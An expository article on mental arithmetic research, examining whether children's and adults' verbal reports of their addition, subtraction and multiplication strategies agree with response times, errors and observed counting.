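# Checking verbal reports of arithmetic strategies against response times and other evidence

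## Strategies, response times and verbal reports in mental arithmetic

Mental arithmetic is calculation done in the head. Psychologists who study it want to know how people get from a problem such as 6 + 7 to the answer 13, and one way to find out is to ask them. After each problem, the researcher asks something like "How did you get that?", and the child or adult describes counting up, working from an easier sum, or simply knowing the answer. The method is easy to use and yields an account of every answer, which few other measures do. But it assumes that people can observe, or at least remember, how their minds produced a result, and psychologists have disputed that assumption since at least the 1920s. Researchers therefore compare the accounts with evidence that doesn't depend on the person's word, such as response times, mistakes, lip and finger movements, and brain activity.

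### Four ways to add 6 and 7

In this field, a strategy is the procedure a person uses on one problem. A child may switch strategies from one problem to the next, or when given the same problem a day later.

To solve 6 + 7, a child who counts from one counts to six for the first number and then on to thirteen. With the min strategy, the child starts at the larger of the two numbers being added (the addends) and counts up by the smaller: "7", then "8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13". The name comes from "minimum", because the smaller addend determines the number of counts. With decomposition, the child breaks the problem into easier ones, such as 6 + 6 = 12 and then 12 + 1 = 13. With retrieval, the child recalls 13 directly from memory, with no steps in between. Psychologists call everything other than retrieval a procedural strategy. Children also guess.

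The min strategy takes six counts here and counting from one takes thirteen, but this difference overstates the saving. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, points out that young children are slower and make more errors per count when they start from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. Children favour the min strategy on 9 + 1, where it needs a tenth of the counts. Kindergarteners and first graders count from one more often on 5 + 5, where the min strategy needs half the counts, than on 9 + 1.

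Response times and errors both rise as the numbers in a problem get larger. This problem-size effect appears in adults as well as children. Counting would explain it, since larger numbers need more counts. Slower retrieval of larger sums would also explain it, as would a mixture in which people retrieve the small sums and count on the large ones. Much of the argument over strategy reports arises because all three explanations fit the same broad pattern.

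### How response times can point to a process

Response time is the interval from when a problem appears to when the person starts to answer. Because different procedures need different numbers of steps on the same sum, response times across many problems can reveal more about strategy than a single time, which reveals almost nothing.

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, made this idea precise. They imagined a mental counter that a child can set to any number and then advance one step at a time. Setting the counter takes the same time for any number, and all steps take equal time. The response time is then a + bx, where x is the number of steps, b is the time per step, and a covers everything else, including reading the problem and giving the answer. Five counting procedures are possible, and they differ only in x.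 Here is what each requires on 3 + 6 and on 5 + 4.

| Counting procedure | Steps on 3 + 6 | Steps on 5 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, count both addends | 9 | 9 |
| Start at the first addend, count the second | 6 | 4 |
| Start at the second addend, count the first | 3 | 5 |
| Start at the smaller addend, count the larger | 6 | 5 |
| Start at the larger addend, count the smaller (min) | 3 | 4 |

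Both sums come to 9, so a child who counts everything from zero should need equal time for them. A child who uses the min strategy thinks "6, 7, 8, 9" for the one and "5, 6, 7, 8, 9" for the other, and should therefore be slower on 5 + 4 by exactly one count:

response time = a + b × smaller addend

3 + 6: a + 3b  
5 + 4: a + 4b

Suppes and Groen tested the five equations on thirty first graders, who answered every sum with a total of up to 5 by pressing a numbered button. The children made too few errors to analyze, so the researchers used the times of correct answers on the third day of testing, leaving out two problems with unusually long times. The min equation fitted best, with a at about 3.26 seconds and b at about 0.71 seconds per count. With those values, the equation gives roughly 5.4 seconds for 3 + 6 and 6.1 seconds for 5 + 4, the larger sums above. These figures only illustrate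 how the equation works, since the children never saw such sums.

Groen's 1967 dissertation, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, took the same approach with first graders. In 1972 he and John Parkman published the version that later researchers cite as the min model. Siegler describes it as the accepted account of first and second graders' addition for the next fifteen years. Its linear prediction held for groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education.

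Even so, a good fit does not show that the children counted, as Suppes and Groen had said of their own result. A model in which the child looks the answer up in a memorised table would make exactly the same predictions as the min equation if its scanning times were chosen suitably. Their sums also had totals no higher than 5, so the smaller addend was always 0, 1 or 2. Special rules for adding 0 and 1 might have produced most of the pattern.

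Averaging creates a further difficulty, which the adult data bring out. Groen and Parkman found that the smaller addend and the total predicted adults' times about equally well. According to Widaman, Geary and colleagues (1985), in *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition*, they took this to mean that adults retrieve simple sums from memory and fall back on counting when retrieval fails. Suppose retrieval takes a constant time r, and that a person counts on a proportion p of trials. The average time for a problem is then

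(1 − p) × r + p × (a + b × smaller addend)

which is again a straight line in the smaller addend, with a slope of p × b. If someone counts at 400 milliseconds a step on one trial in twenty, the averages climb by 20 milliseconds per unit. A researcher who saw only the averages could conclude that this person counts on every trial, very fast, when nineteen answers in twenty came from memory. Mark Ashcraft and John Battaglia offered another reading in 1978. They found that the square of the total predicted adults' times best, and proposed that people search a mental network resembling an addition table, with longer distances in the region of large sums. On that account nobody counts at all.

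The same problem arises when researchers average over people. Widaman and colleagues asked undergraduates to judge whether completed sums were true or false, and tested 22 of them again a week later. For single-digit sums, the min equation fitted the group averages best in both sessions, but it was the best fit for only 13 individuals in the first session and 12 in the second. The best-fitting model changed between sessions for half of the 22. The simple sums were mixed with sums of up to four digits, which may have pushed people towards counting. Psychologists therefore had reason to want evidence about single trials, which verbal reports supply. In 1987 Siegler used children's reports to test the min model.

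### Kinds of report, and two ways they can mislead

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguish concurrent reports, in which people think aloud while solving a problem, from retrospective reports, in which they describe the process afterwards. Most studies of simple arithmetic use retrospective reports, collected immediately after each answer, because a sum that takes a second or two leaves little time to think aloud.

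The wording of the question also matters. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session encourages people to theorise about what they generally do, or what one ought to do. Asking about the problem they have just finished gives them something specific to remember. Ericsson and Simon also distrust leading questions. If the researcher asks "Did you use X?", a person can say yes without recalling how they solved the problem, so a description in the person's own words is stronger evidence.

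Verbal reports can mislead researchers in two ways. A report may lack veridicality, meaning that it does not match the process that produced the answer, because it leaves out steps that occurred or includes steps that did not. The need to report may also change the process itself, an effect called reactivity. Either problem can occur without the other. A person thinking aloud may correctly describe every step but take steps they would never take in silence, while someone who solves a sum in the usual way may then make up an account of it.

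Researchers test for reactivity by comparing the accuracy and response times of people who report their strategies with those of people who work in silence. This comparison cannot establish the veridicality of a report, which requires independent evidence of the process the person used on the trial they described.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, examined both questions with 24 students, whose tasks included adding three three-digit numbers mentally. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy on this task by 14 percentage points compared with working silently. Answers took slightly longer, 15.9 seconds against 14.8, but the difference was not statistically reliable. On some tasks, accuracy also changed when students worked silently but knew they would have to describe their thoughts afterwards.

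To test veridicality, Russo and colleagues compared what the students said under different conditions. Students made about 10 statements per addition problem while thinking aloud. When they reported afterwards with only their answer in view, they made fewer than 8, which suggests forgetting. With the original problem in view they made more than 13, most likely because some of them worked the sum again and described the second attempt. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the think-aloud record is only a report too, so nobody knows which version was most accurate. The problems were also long, with partial totals to hold in mind, so the results may not apply to simple ones such as 3 + 6. Ericsson and Simon cite an earlier study in which a person doing mental multiplication was no slower when speaking each step aloud. Reactivity, the effect of reporting on performance, seems to depend on the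 task in ways that are hard to predict, and Russo and colleagues recommend a silent control group each time.

### Remembering or inferring

Ericsson and Simon hold one of the two classic positions on whether verbal reports are accurate. In their view, people can report whatever passes through short-term memory, the small store that contains what they are attending to. Recognition and retrieval from long-term memory deliver only their end products to this store, so people cannot report how these processes work. Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with arithmetic. Someone who adds 3 and 4 by what they call "table look up" has only the two digits, the plus sign and the 7 in short-term memory, and so has nothing else to report. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 holds a series of intermediate items there, including the 3 to carry and the partial product 315, and could report them.

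Practice and delay should both make such reports less reliable. With enough practice, a process becomes automatic. It runs perhaps ten times faster and no longer leaves its intermediate results in short-term memory, so an expert may be unable to describe steps that a beginner describes easily. After a delay, the person must recall the episode from long-term memory, and after dozens of similar sums may recall the wrong one.

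Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, are far more sceptical. They argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, people pick a cause that seems plausible, often from explanations their culture provides, and they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson's clearest demonstration came from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how much each detail would matter. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated .94 with the real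 effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For ratings of liking, the readers' accounts correlated −.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

None of this work was about arithmetic, so applying it to sums takes some extrapolation, although Nisbett and Wilson include "How did you solve this problem?" among their opening questions. Ericsson and Simon's account implies that children will report counting accurately if they count slowly, in words, and the researcher asks at once. It does not imply this when counting is too fast for inner speech, and Widaman and colleagues suspected that their undergraduates did something like this when adding columns of digits. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, a child says "I counted" because that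 is how children usually solve such sums, so the report will be right on problems where most children count, unless this child did something unusual.

If Ericsson and Simon are right, decomposition should be the easiest strategy to report, because a person who solves 6 + 7 by way of 6 + 6 has to hold the 12 in mind before adding one. A follower of Nisbett and Wilson would reply that the person could say "double six and one more" because a teacher had recommended it, or because it is what an onlooker might guess from the problem. This objection is weaker for the min strategy, which is counting up from the larger number, at least for children in the 1960s. Suppes and Groen note that most first-grade teachers taught no explicit procedure for these sums, so a child who described the min strategy was probably not repeating a lesson.

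The two positions are closest on retrieval. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which people asked for their mother's maiden name produce it at once but, if asked how they found it, can say only that it came to them. Ericsson and Simon expect this too, because retrieval leaves no intermediate steps to report. But an automatic procedure leaves none either, so on their theory "I just knew it" is weak evidence that a person retrieved the answer. It is even weaker evidence on Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because an adult who believes that adults know their sums by heart will say it however they got the answer.

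The positions differ most sharply over repeated answers to the same sum. Suppose a child retrieves the answer to 3 + 6 on Monday and counts it out on Tuesday. If Ericsson and Simon are right, the child's reports should change accordingly, because the child has a different experience to remember each day. If the reports come from beliefs about how people solve 3 + 6, they should not reflect the change, because those beliefs are the same on both days.

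## Response times sorted by the strategy people report

If children accurately report the strategy they use on each trial, their response times should change whenever the reported strategy does. To check this, the researcher asks after each answer how the child got it and records the strategy beside the response time. After the session, the researcher groups the trials by reported strategy, such as counting up from the larger number or just knowing the answer, and analyzes each group separately.

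If the reports are accurate, response times should follow a different pattern for each reported strategy. The min equation should fit the times on trials where children report the min strategy, while times should depend only on the total where they report counting from one. Retrieval should be fast, and there is no reason to expect its times to depend on how many counts a child would need to solve the problem by counting. If the reports were unrelated to the strategies children used, every group would contain the same mixture of strategies, and the min equation would fit all the groups about equally well.

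The researcher stops the clock before asking which strategy the person used, so composing the report can't lengthen the recorded response time. Asking for reports could lengthen that time only if people know the question is coming.

### Children's addition

Siegler applied this method to kindergarteners, first graders and second graders in a 1987 paper, *The perils of averaging data over strategies*. He first averaged the times over all trials, as earlier researchers had. The averages rose linearly with the smaller addend, as the min model predicts. From these averages alone, he would have reached the usual conclusion that first and second graders consistently add by counting up from the larger number.

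The children, however, reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials, and they mentioned four other approaches. Most children reported at least three approaches, so the variety did not arise simply because some children counted while others remembered.

Siegler then divided the times by report. On trials where children said they had used the min strategy, the smaller addend accounted for 86% of the variance in response times (a correlation of about .93). It predicted times better on these trials than in his data as a whole or in earlier studies. On trials with any other report, the smaller addend never accounted for as much as 40% of the variance (a correlation below about .63), and it did poorly against other predictors. Some groups may have held few trials, which would make their averages noisy and weaken the fit of any equation, but noise would not explain why other predictors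 did better.

The averages fitted a model that described little more than a third of the trials. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose children retrieve an answer in 2 seconds or count it out in 6, whatever the numbers in the sum, and retrieve less often as the smaller addend grows.

| Smaller addend | Trials with retrieval | Trials with counting | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
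| 1 | 80% | 20% | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 3.6 s |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 4.4 s |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 5.2 s |

The averages lie exactly on a straight line that rises by 0.8 seconds each time the smaller addend goes up by one. A researcher who believed in the min model would take 0.8 seconds to be the time for one count, but no procedure in the example slows by that amount, and the line comes entirely from the changing mixture of procedures.

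Real children's choices also vary with the problem, as their preference for the min strategy on 9 + 1 showed. Siegler found that they retrieved answers most often when both addends were small, and counted from one mainly when both were large. Children therefore tended to use slower strategies as the smaller addend increased, which by itself would raise the average response times.

Siegler's computer simulation of addition may explain these choices. In the simulation, each sum is linked to several answers with different strengths. For example, 5 + 3 is linked to the wrong answers 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 has 80% of the total strength, so retrieval produces 3 on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers. The simulation gives a retrieved answer only if the strength of its link exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise,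 it selects a strategy again and may count instead. Small sums therefore tend to be answered from memory and large ones by counting, even though the simulation has no rule for treating them differently.

### Children's subtraction

Subtraction had its own counting model. In 1975 Woods, Resnick and Groen gave second and fourth graders 54 subtraction problems with single-digit numbers and compared several equations with their times. Their analysis suggested that children either count down from the larger number or count up from the smaller one, whichever takes fewer steps. For 9 − 2 a child would count down two, "8, 7". For 9 − 7 the child would count up two from 7, "8, 9", and answer with the number of counts. The predicted time for m − n is

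response time = a + b × (n or m − n, whichever is smaller)

so 9 − 2 and 9 − 7 should both be quick, and 9 − 4 and 9 − 5 should both be slow.

In 1989 Siegler gave a second warning in *Hazards of mental chronometry*, using children's subtraction as the example. Mental chronometry is the practice of inferring mental processes from how long they take. The equation above can fit a child's times even when the child doesn't count on every problem. A child who remembers that 7 and 2 make 9 can answer 9 − 7 quickly without counting, and if the same child counts to solve 9 − 5, the times will rise as the counting model predicts. Because the model already allows for two procedures, it can also fit a good deal of variety that a stricter model could not. By asking the child after each problem, the researcher can at least separate the trials on which the child claims to have counted and check whether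 the equation holds for those.

### The problem-size effect in adults

Psychologists usually assumed that adults, by contrast, retrieve every simple sum from memory and have done so since the end of elementary school. Geary and Wiley (1991), in *Cognitive Addition*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested this assumption. If it is right, the reason adults are slower on 9 + 6 than on 3 + 4 must lie in memory. One possible explanation is Ashcraft and Battaglia's table-like network. Another is that people practise small sums more because they meet them more often.

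Both explanations may be trying to account for a slowdown in retrieval that is smaller than it looks. Here again are invented numbers. Suppose an adult takes 900 milliseconds to retrieve any sum and 1,600 milliseconds to work one out. The adult retrieves a small sum on 95% of trials and a large one on 60%. The averages are

small sum: 0.95 × 900 + 0.05 × 1,600 = 935 ms  
large sum: 0.60 × 900 + 0.40 × 1,600 = 1,180 ms

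The large sum takes 245 milliseconds longer on average, although each strategy takes the same time for both sums. The difference arises entirely because people use retrieval less often for the large sum, by 35 percentage points, and calculation takes 700 milliseconds longer than retrieval (0.35 × 700 = 245). If a researcher removed the calculation trials, both sums would average 900 milliseconds and there would be no problem-size effect.

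In practice, the choice of strategy, the speed of retrieval and the speed of calculation can all change together. Suppose that on the large sum retrieval takes 950 milliseconds and calculation 1,800. The average rises to 1,290, which makes the problem-size effect 355 milliseconds. Choosing calculation more often still accounts for 245 of these, slower retrieval for 30 (50 milliseconds on 60% of trials) and slower calculation for 80 (200 milliseconds on 40% of trials). Looking only at retrieval trials would shrink the effect to 50 milliseconds. A theory of memory has to explain those 50 milliseconds, not the full 355, most of which comes from people calculating more often and more slowly.

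LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996), in *Selection of procedures in mental addition*, tested this idea from research on children in adults. They concluded that the problem-size effect in simple addition arises mainly because people choose procedures other than retrieval on larger problems (those with sums above 10). It makes sense for the change to come there, because a person who has forgotten 9 + 6 can move one from the 6 to the 9 and add 10 and 5, but 3 + 4 has no such convenient shortcut. The choice of procedure does not explain the whole effect, since some of it remains even on trials that people report as retrieval.

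The result was a problem for the table-like models of memory. Their supporters had relied on how well measures of problem size, such as the square of the sum, predicted average response times. But if the averages mix retrieval with calculation, a measure can predict them well because it is correlated with how often people calculate. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence about how memory is organised.

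Adults also report using procedures in multiplication, which many people learn by reciting tables. *Multiple routes to solution of single-digit multiplication problems* (LeFevre, Bisanz and colleagues, 1996) describes two studies in which undergraduates reported direct retrieval on about 80% of trials. On the rest, they reported applying rules, such as anything times 0 is 0; adding repeatedly, such as turning 2 × 4 into 4 + 4; running through a series, such as "5, 10, 15" for 3 × 5; or deriving the answer from a fact they knew, such as getting 6 × 7 from 6 × 6.

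With the invented times above, working out even 20% of answers would add 140 milliseconds to an adult's average. The list also shows that "not retrieval" is a loose category, since applying the rule for zero should be much faster than adding the same number several times. A researcher who groups both as procedures is again averaging over different strategies, which brings back part of the problem that the sorting was meant to remove.

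The pattern is more abrupt in adults' subtraction. Seyler, Kirk and Ashcraft (2003), in *Elementary Subtraction*, tested adults on the 100 basic subtraction facts, which reverse the single-digit additions. Response times and errors jumped at problems that start from 11, such as 11 − 4, rather than climbing smoothly with the size of the numbers. In one of the four experiments, participants also reported their strategies immediately after answering, and reports of strategies other than retrieval jumped at the same problems. This shared jump is stronger evidence that the three measures are connected than a shared smooth rise would be. Almost everything about arithmetic gets harder as the numbers grow, so all three could rise together without being connected, but they are less likely to jump in the same place by coincidence.

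### Comparing groups and following practice

Averages can also mislead when researchers compare people. Suppose Ann takes 900 milliseconds to retrieve an answer and 1,600 to calculate one, while Ben is 100 milliseconds faster at each. If Ann retrieves 90% of her answers and Ben retrieves 60% of his, Ann's average is 970 milliseconds and Ben's is 1,080, because Ben uses the slower strategy more often.

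Geary and Wiley had this danger in mind when they compared younger and older adults. Earlier research had found that older people respond more slowly on many tasks, and one suggested reason was that they use slower strategies. Geary and Wiley tested 60 undergraduates, aged 18 to 31, and 60 retired university staff and their spouses, aged 60 to 82. Each person solved 40 single-digit additions on a computer, speaking the answer into a microphone that stopped the clock. The sums used the digits from 2 to 9 and left out ties such as 4 + 4, which people tend to find easy. The researchers told people to use whatever strategy made the answer easiest to get, and recorded a strategy for every trial. Besides retrieval, they found decomposition and counting up from the larger number. They also looked for finger counting, but nobody reported it and they saw none.

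The undergraduates were faster overall, but the older adults had the more mature mix of strategies, which in Siegler's model means they came closer to retrieving every sum. The older adults' choice of strategies therefore can't explain why they took longer and, if anything, would have made up for some of their slowness.

Geary and Wiley then divided the response times from only the retrieval trials into components. They found no reliable age difference in the rate at which people retrieved sums from memory. The older adults may have been slower at reading the digits and speaking the answer. Averages over all trials could not have supported this conclusion, because they would have combined a difference in speed with a difference in strategy that had the opposite effect on response times. But the conclusion depends on the strategy records. If the older adults had called more of their quick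 calculations retrieval than the younger adults did, the two groups' retrieval trials would not have been comparable.

In *Cognitive arithmetic across cultures* (2001), Jamie Campbell and Qilin Xue used reports in a similar way to compare three groups of university students: Canadians of non-Asian origin, Canadians of Chinese origin, and Chinese students who had gone to school in Asia. The students solved simple problems in all four operations and described their strategies. The two Chinese groups performed about equally well, despite their different schooling, and both did better than the non-Asian Canadians. Campbell and Xue therefore attributed the advantage to cultural factors outside formal schooling. The reports and times together suggested two reasons for the non-Asian Canadians' weaker performance: they used procedures more often, and they retrieved answers from memory less efficiently.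 All three groups reported using procedures on the larger subtraction and division problems, so even the most skilled students did not retrieve every answer.

The same reasoning applies to one group of people followed over time. Lemaire and Siegler (1995), in *Four aspects of strategic change*, assessed French second graders three times during the year in which they learned multiplication. They found that gains in speed and accuracy can reflect any of four changes: a child might acquire a new strategy, use the most efficient of the old ones more often, carry out each strategy more efficiently, or choose better which strategy suits which problem. A teacher can't tell from the average time which of these changes a child has made.

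Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, produced a particularly clear case. The power law of practice is a regularity that psychologists have found in many skills: people get faster with practice, but each further repetition helps less than the one before. In its simplest form

response time = b × N<sup>−c</sup>

where N is the number of times the person has practised, b is the time on the first attempt and c sets how quickly the gains accumulate. Rickard taught people artificial operations that resembled arithmetic. They could not know the answers in advance, so they had to start by calculating. By about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, they had moved entirely to memory.

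The power law did not fit the data as a whole, but it fit calculation and memory separately. While people are switching from calculation to memory, the average time also falls because a growing share of the answers comes from the faster strategy, and this bends the curve. Rickard's experiments add to Siegler's because they tested a regularity about learning rather than an equation for counting, and the data again became orderly only after he separated the strategies. The artificial task also gives the researcher more control over what people could have remembered, but it is less like adding 3 and 6, which adults have done for most of their lives.

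### The shape of the response times

An average throws away most of the information in a set of response times. If a person gives a hundred answers, most fall close together and a few take much longer, so that a graph of them has a hump on the left and a long tail on the right. Psychologists often describe this shape with the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each response time as the sum of two parts. One part varies symmetrically around a value μ (mu), following the familiar bell curve. The other comes from an exponential distribution, which is usually small and occasionally large, with an average of τ (tau). The overall average is

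average response time = μ + τ

Roughly speaking, μ locates the hump and τ measures the tail.

Campbell and Penner-Wilger (2006), in *Calculation latency*, applied this description to mental arithmetic. Their subtitle, "The μ of memory and the τ of transformation", links μ to retrieval and τ to procedures that transform a problem into something else. In the invented example, the average rose by 245 milliseconds, from 935 to 1,180. Two different changes could produce that rise, and the averages alone don't show which one occurred. If μ stays at 800 and τ goes from 135 to 380, the tail lengthens but the person's quickest answers are about as quick as before, which is what one would expect from someone who calculates more often. If τ stays at 135 and μ goes from 800 to 1,045, the quickest answers slow along with all the others, which is what one would expect from someone whose retrieval has become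 slower.

Unlike sorting by report, calculating μ and τ uses only the times, so people's beliefs about how they do arithmetic don't affect the results, except insofar as having to report changes what they do. If people report using procedures more often on large problems, and τ rises on those problems while μ stays the same, then two different kinds of evidence suggest that people use procedures more often on large problems.

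A long tail can arise without calculation, though. Someone whose attention wanders now and then will have one, and so will someone who sometimes needs a few attempts to recall a fact. And if a person calculates on most trials, calculation makes up the hump as well as the tail, so a change to calculation would raise μ too. The parameters describe the shape of the times, and connecting them to memory or calculation takes a further argument. They also describe many trials at once, so a long tail may suggest that a person calculated on a tenth of the trials without identifying which ones.

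### How much inaccuracy the method would miss

Siegler concluded that children used each strategy on the trials where they reported using it. The 86% fit makes it hard to believe that the reports were random, but it leaves open how many false reports could go unnoticed.

The min equation can fit a group of trials closely even when a substantial minority do not belong there. Suppose that each count takes 0.7 seconds, that one report in ten of the min strategy is false because the child really retrieved the answer, and that the false reports are spread evenly over the problems. Since retrieval time does not depend on the smaller addend, including these trials lowers the slope from 0.7 to 0.63 seconds per unit but leaves the line as straight as before. The researcher estimates the time per count from the same data, and so cannot tell that it should have been 0.7. With one false report in four,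 the slope would be about 0.53, which is still believable for a child. The evidence therefore supports the reports as a group, but it is a much less reliable guide to what one child did on one sum.

Reports of retrieval are even harder to check this way. Response times for counting should follow a particular line, but those for retrieval should only be short and fairly even. Times reported as retrieval could fit that description even if a few came from quick calculations.

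Comparing the groups also creates a selection problem, even if every report is true. In Siegler's simulation, a person states a retrieved answer only when its link to the problem is strong enough, so the large problems in the retrieval trials are the ones that person knows well. Comparing retrieval times by problem size then means comparing the best-known large problems with nearly all of the small ones, which could make retrieval seem less sensitive to size than it is. The times on calculation trials may also include failed attempts at retrieval. As Geary and Wiley describe the model, a person may try to retrieve an answer first and calculate only if that fails, though they will probably mention only the calculation.

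More troubling, the speed of the answer may shape the report. A person who has just answered 9 + 6 knows roughly how long it took. If the answer came at once, the person may naturally say "I remembered it", and if it took a while, they may suppose that they must have worked it out. They would then be making the kind of inference that Nisbett and Wilson describe, with their own speed as the clue. Sorting times by report would amount to sorting fast answers from slow ones, so the two measures would be bound to agree.

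In another invented example, an adult retrieves every answer from memory, taking 200 milliseconds longer for the large problem. The adult says "I remembered it" after any answer that took less than 1,250 milliseconds and claims to have worked out the rest.

| | Small problem | Large problem |
|---|---|---|
| Times of five answers (ms) | 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,400 |
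| Average of all five | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Answers reported as remembered | 5 | 3 |
| Average of those reported as remembered | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The adult reports retrieval less often on the large problem, and the reported procedures are slower than the reported retrievals. Removing the trials reported as procedures halves the problem-size effect. These results resemble the evidence that adults change strategies, even though this adult used only one. The jump in response times that Seyler, Kirk and Ashcraft found at 11 does not settle the matter either, since people who judged their strategy by speed would change their reports at the same point.

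The idea that people infer their strategy from how long they took fits Siegler's findings with children badly. If the children had said "I counted up" whenever an answer took a middling amount of time, the times in that group would all have been middling, whatever the sum, and the smaller addend would have predicted them less well than it predicted the times as a whole. Siegler found that it predicted them better. There is also little in a response time to show which procedure a person used. The undergraduates in LeFevre and colleagues' multiplication studies distinguished running through 5, 10, 15 from working from a known fact, though either could take a second and a half. They might have made up the details, but they would have needed more than a sense of time to do it.

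Geary and Wiley's results also count against the simplest version. If everyone applied the same cut-off, the older adults, who were slower, should have reported more calculation than the undergraduates. Instead, the older adults' mix of strategies was closer to pure retrieval. They might still have judged each answer against their own usual speed, which would give slower people a later cut-off.

An experiment in Metcalfe's doctoral thesis (2010) leaves more room for doubt. Participants practised additions written in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", and then solved new problems that combined the same words, such as "four + six". They reported more retrieval on the new problems, and Metcalfe concluded that a familiar-looking problem encourages people to try retrieval. That may be right, since adults have met 4 + 6 many times outside the laboratory. But practice with the words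 could also have made the new problems quicker to read or made them feel familiar, and participants may have taken the ease of answering as a sign that they had remembered the answer.

Asking about the same sum on different days can show that reports do not come from fixed beliefs, but people could still be inferring their strategy from how long each answer took, which is the same delay the researcher uses to check the report. Kirk and Ashcraft, who challenged LeFevre and colleagues' conclusions in 2001, questioned the reports themselves. Response times are a fairly demanding test of reports of counting, since a child would have to get both the strategy and its particular pattern of times right, but they offer much weaker support for reports of "I remembered it".

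## Children's reports compared with overt counting, errors and sudden speed-ups

If children judge from the speed of an answer whether they counted or remembered it, their reports will agree with the response times whatever they did. An observer can check the reports without relying on speed, because many young children count aloud, move their lips or put up fingers. Wrong answers can help too, because different procedures tend to produce different errors.

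### What an onlooker can learn

If a child whispers "7, 8, 9" and then claims to have remembered the answer, the report is wrong or at least incomplete. But if the child makes the same claim after sitting still, an observer learns very little, because the child may have counted silently. Older children count silently more often and also retrieve more answers from memory, so observers see less counting as children get older.

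A child's errors can suggest which procedure the child used, even when there is no visible sign of it. Siegler gives the multiplication examples below, and the same reasoning applies to addition.

| Problem | Procedure | Slip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | Min strategy | Counts "7" as the first of the six counts | 12 |
| 7 + 6 | Decomposition into 6 + 6 + 1 | Forgets to add the 1 | 12 |
| 8 × 4 | Adding fours | Adds seven or nine fours | 28 or 36 |
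| 8 × 4 | Adding fours | Adds eight fours but makes a small mistake | 33 |

A single error seldom shows which strategy a child used. A child who answers 12 to 7 + 6 may have miscounted or may have left out the last step of a decomposition. The multiplication errors in the table are also the ones that children make most often when they retrieve answers, and that adults make under time pressure. In Siegler's simulation, each answer the child states, right or wrong, becomes more strongly linked to the problem. A child who sometimes adds nine fours instead of eight will come to link 8 × 4 with 36, and may later retrieve 36 without adding. The answer 36 may therefore reflect how the child learned the problem more than the strategy the child used this time.

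Errors are more useful when many are analysed together. If children's wrong answers are mostly neighbouring multiples when they report repeated addition, but scattered when they say they guessed, the reports must carry some information. But children who are good enough at arithmetic to have several strategies don't make many errors, so errors can't be used to check most trials.

### Agreement between children and observers

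In *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic*, Wu, Meyer and colleagues (2008) compared asking, watching and timing children as ways of finding out how they solved sums. They tested 59 second and third graders from the San Francisco Bay Area. Their results cover 39 typically achieving children and 20 low achieving in mathematics, although their description of the participants gives 31 and 28. Each child solved 24 additions with sums from 6 to 25, and could count on fingers, count aloud or "just remember the answer". The experimenter noted any signs of counting, pressed a key when the child answered, and then asked which strategy the child had used. Wu and colleagues excluded about 7% of trials, on which children guessed, used decomposition or did something else, and sorted the rest into counting and retrieval.

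The children's reports agreed with the experimenter's observations with a kappa of .948. Kappa is a measure of how far two people agree beyond the level that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the child and the observer always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is very common. Suppose a child and an observer each say "counted" on 90% of trials. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "counted" on 81% of trials and both would say "retrieved" on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 90% of trials, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or .44. If each said "counted" half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreement on 90% of trials would give a kappa of .80.

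In the study, typically achieving children used retrieval on 52% of trials and low-achieving children on 38%. Assuming that the kappa covers only counting and retrieval, child and experimenter disagreed on about 3 trials in 100. In the most common disagreement, the child reported retrieval but the experimenter had noticed the child's fingers or lips moving. Agreement was similarly high in the two groups (.944 and .954, respectively).

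However, the observations were not independent of the children's reports, because the same experimenter watched the child and heard the explanation. Wu and colleagues mention no second observer who judged the behaviour without hearing the explanation. Taking notes while the child was still working gives some protection against bias, but the experimenter could still interpret an ambiguous movement in light of what the child said next.

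When a child counts silently and says so, an observer relying on behaviour alone would record retrieval, which would disagree with the child's report. Eight-year-olds presumably do this sometimes, yet disagreements more often went the other way. Perhaps these children rarely counted without some visible sign, or perhaps the experimenters recorded counting when they heard "I counted in my head".

In many studies, researchers combine children's behaviour and reports from the start. In *Understanding arithmetic concepts*, two experimenters watched videos of children solving additions and subtractions, and classified each trial using both the child's behaviour and explanation. They agreed 94% of the time. This figure measures agreement between the experimenters, not the accuracy of the children's reports. If a child gave a false explanation and did nothing to contradict it, both experimenters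 could record the same wrong strategy.

Response times were a more independent measure in Wu and colleagues' study, because the experimenter stopped the clock before asking for the report. The cut-off that best separated counting from retrieval was 3,662.5 milliseconds. Treating slower answers as counting and faster ones as retrieval correctly classified 78.7% of the counting trials and 72.1% of the retrieval trials. If the two kinds of trial were equally common, agreement would be about 75% and kappa about .51, far below the kappa of .948 between child and experimenter.

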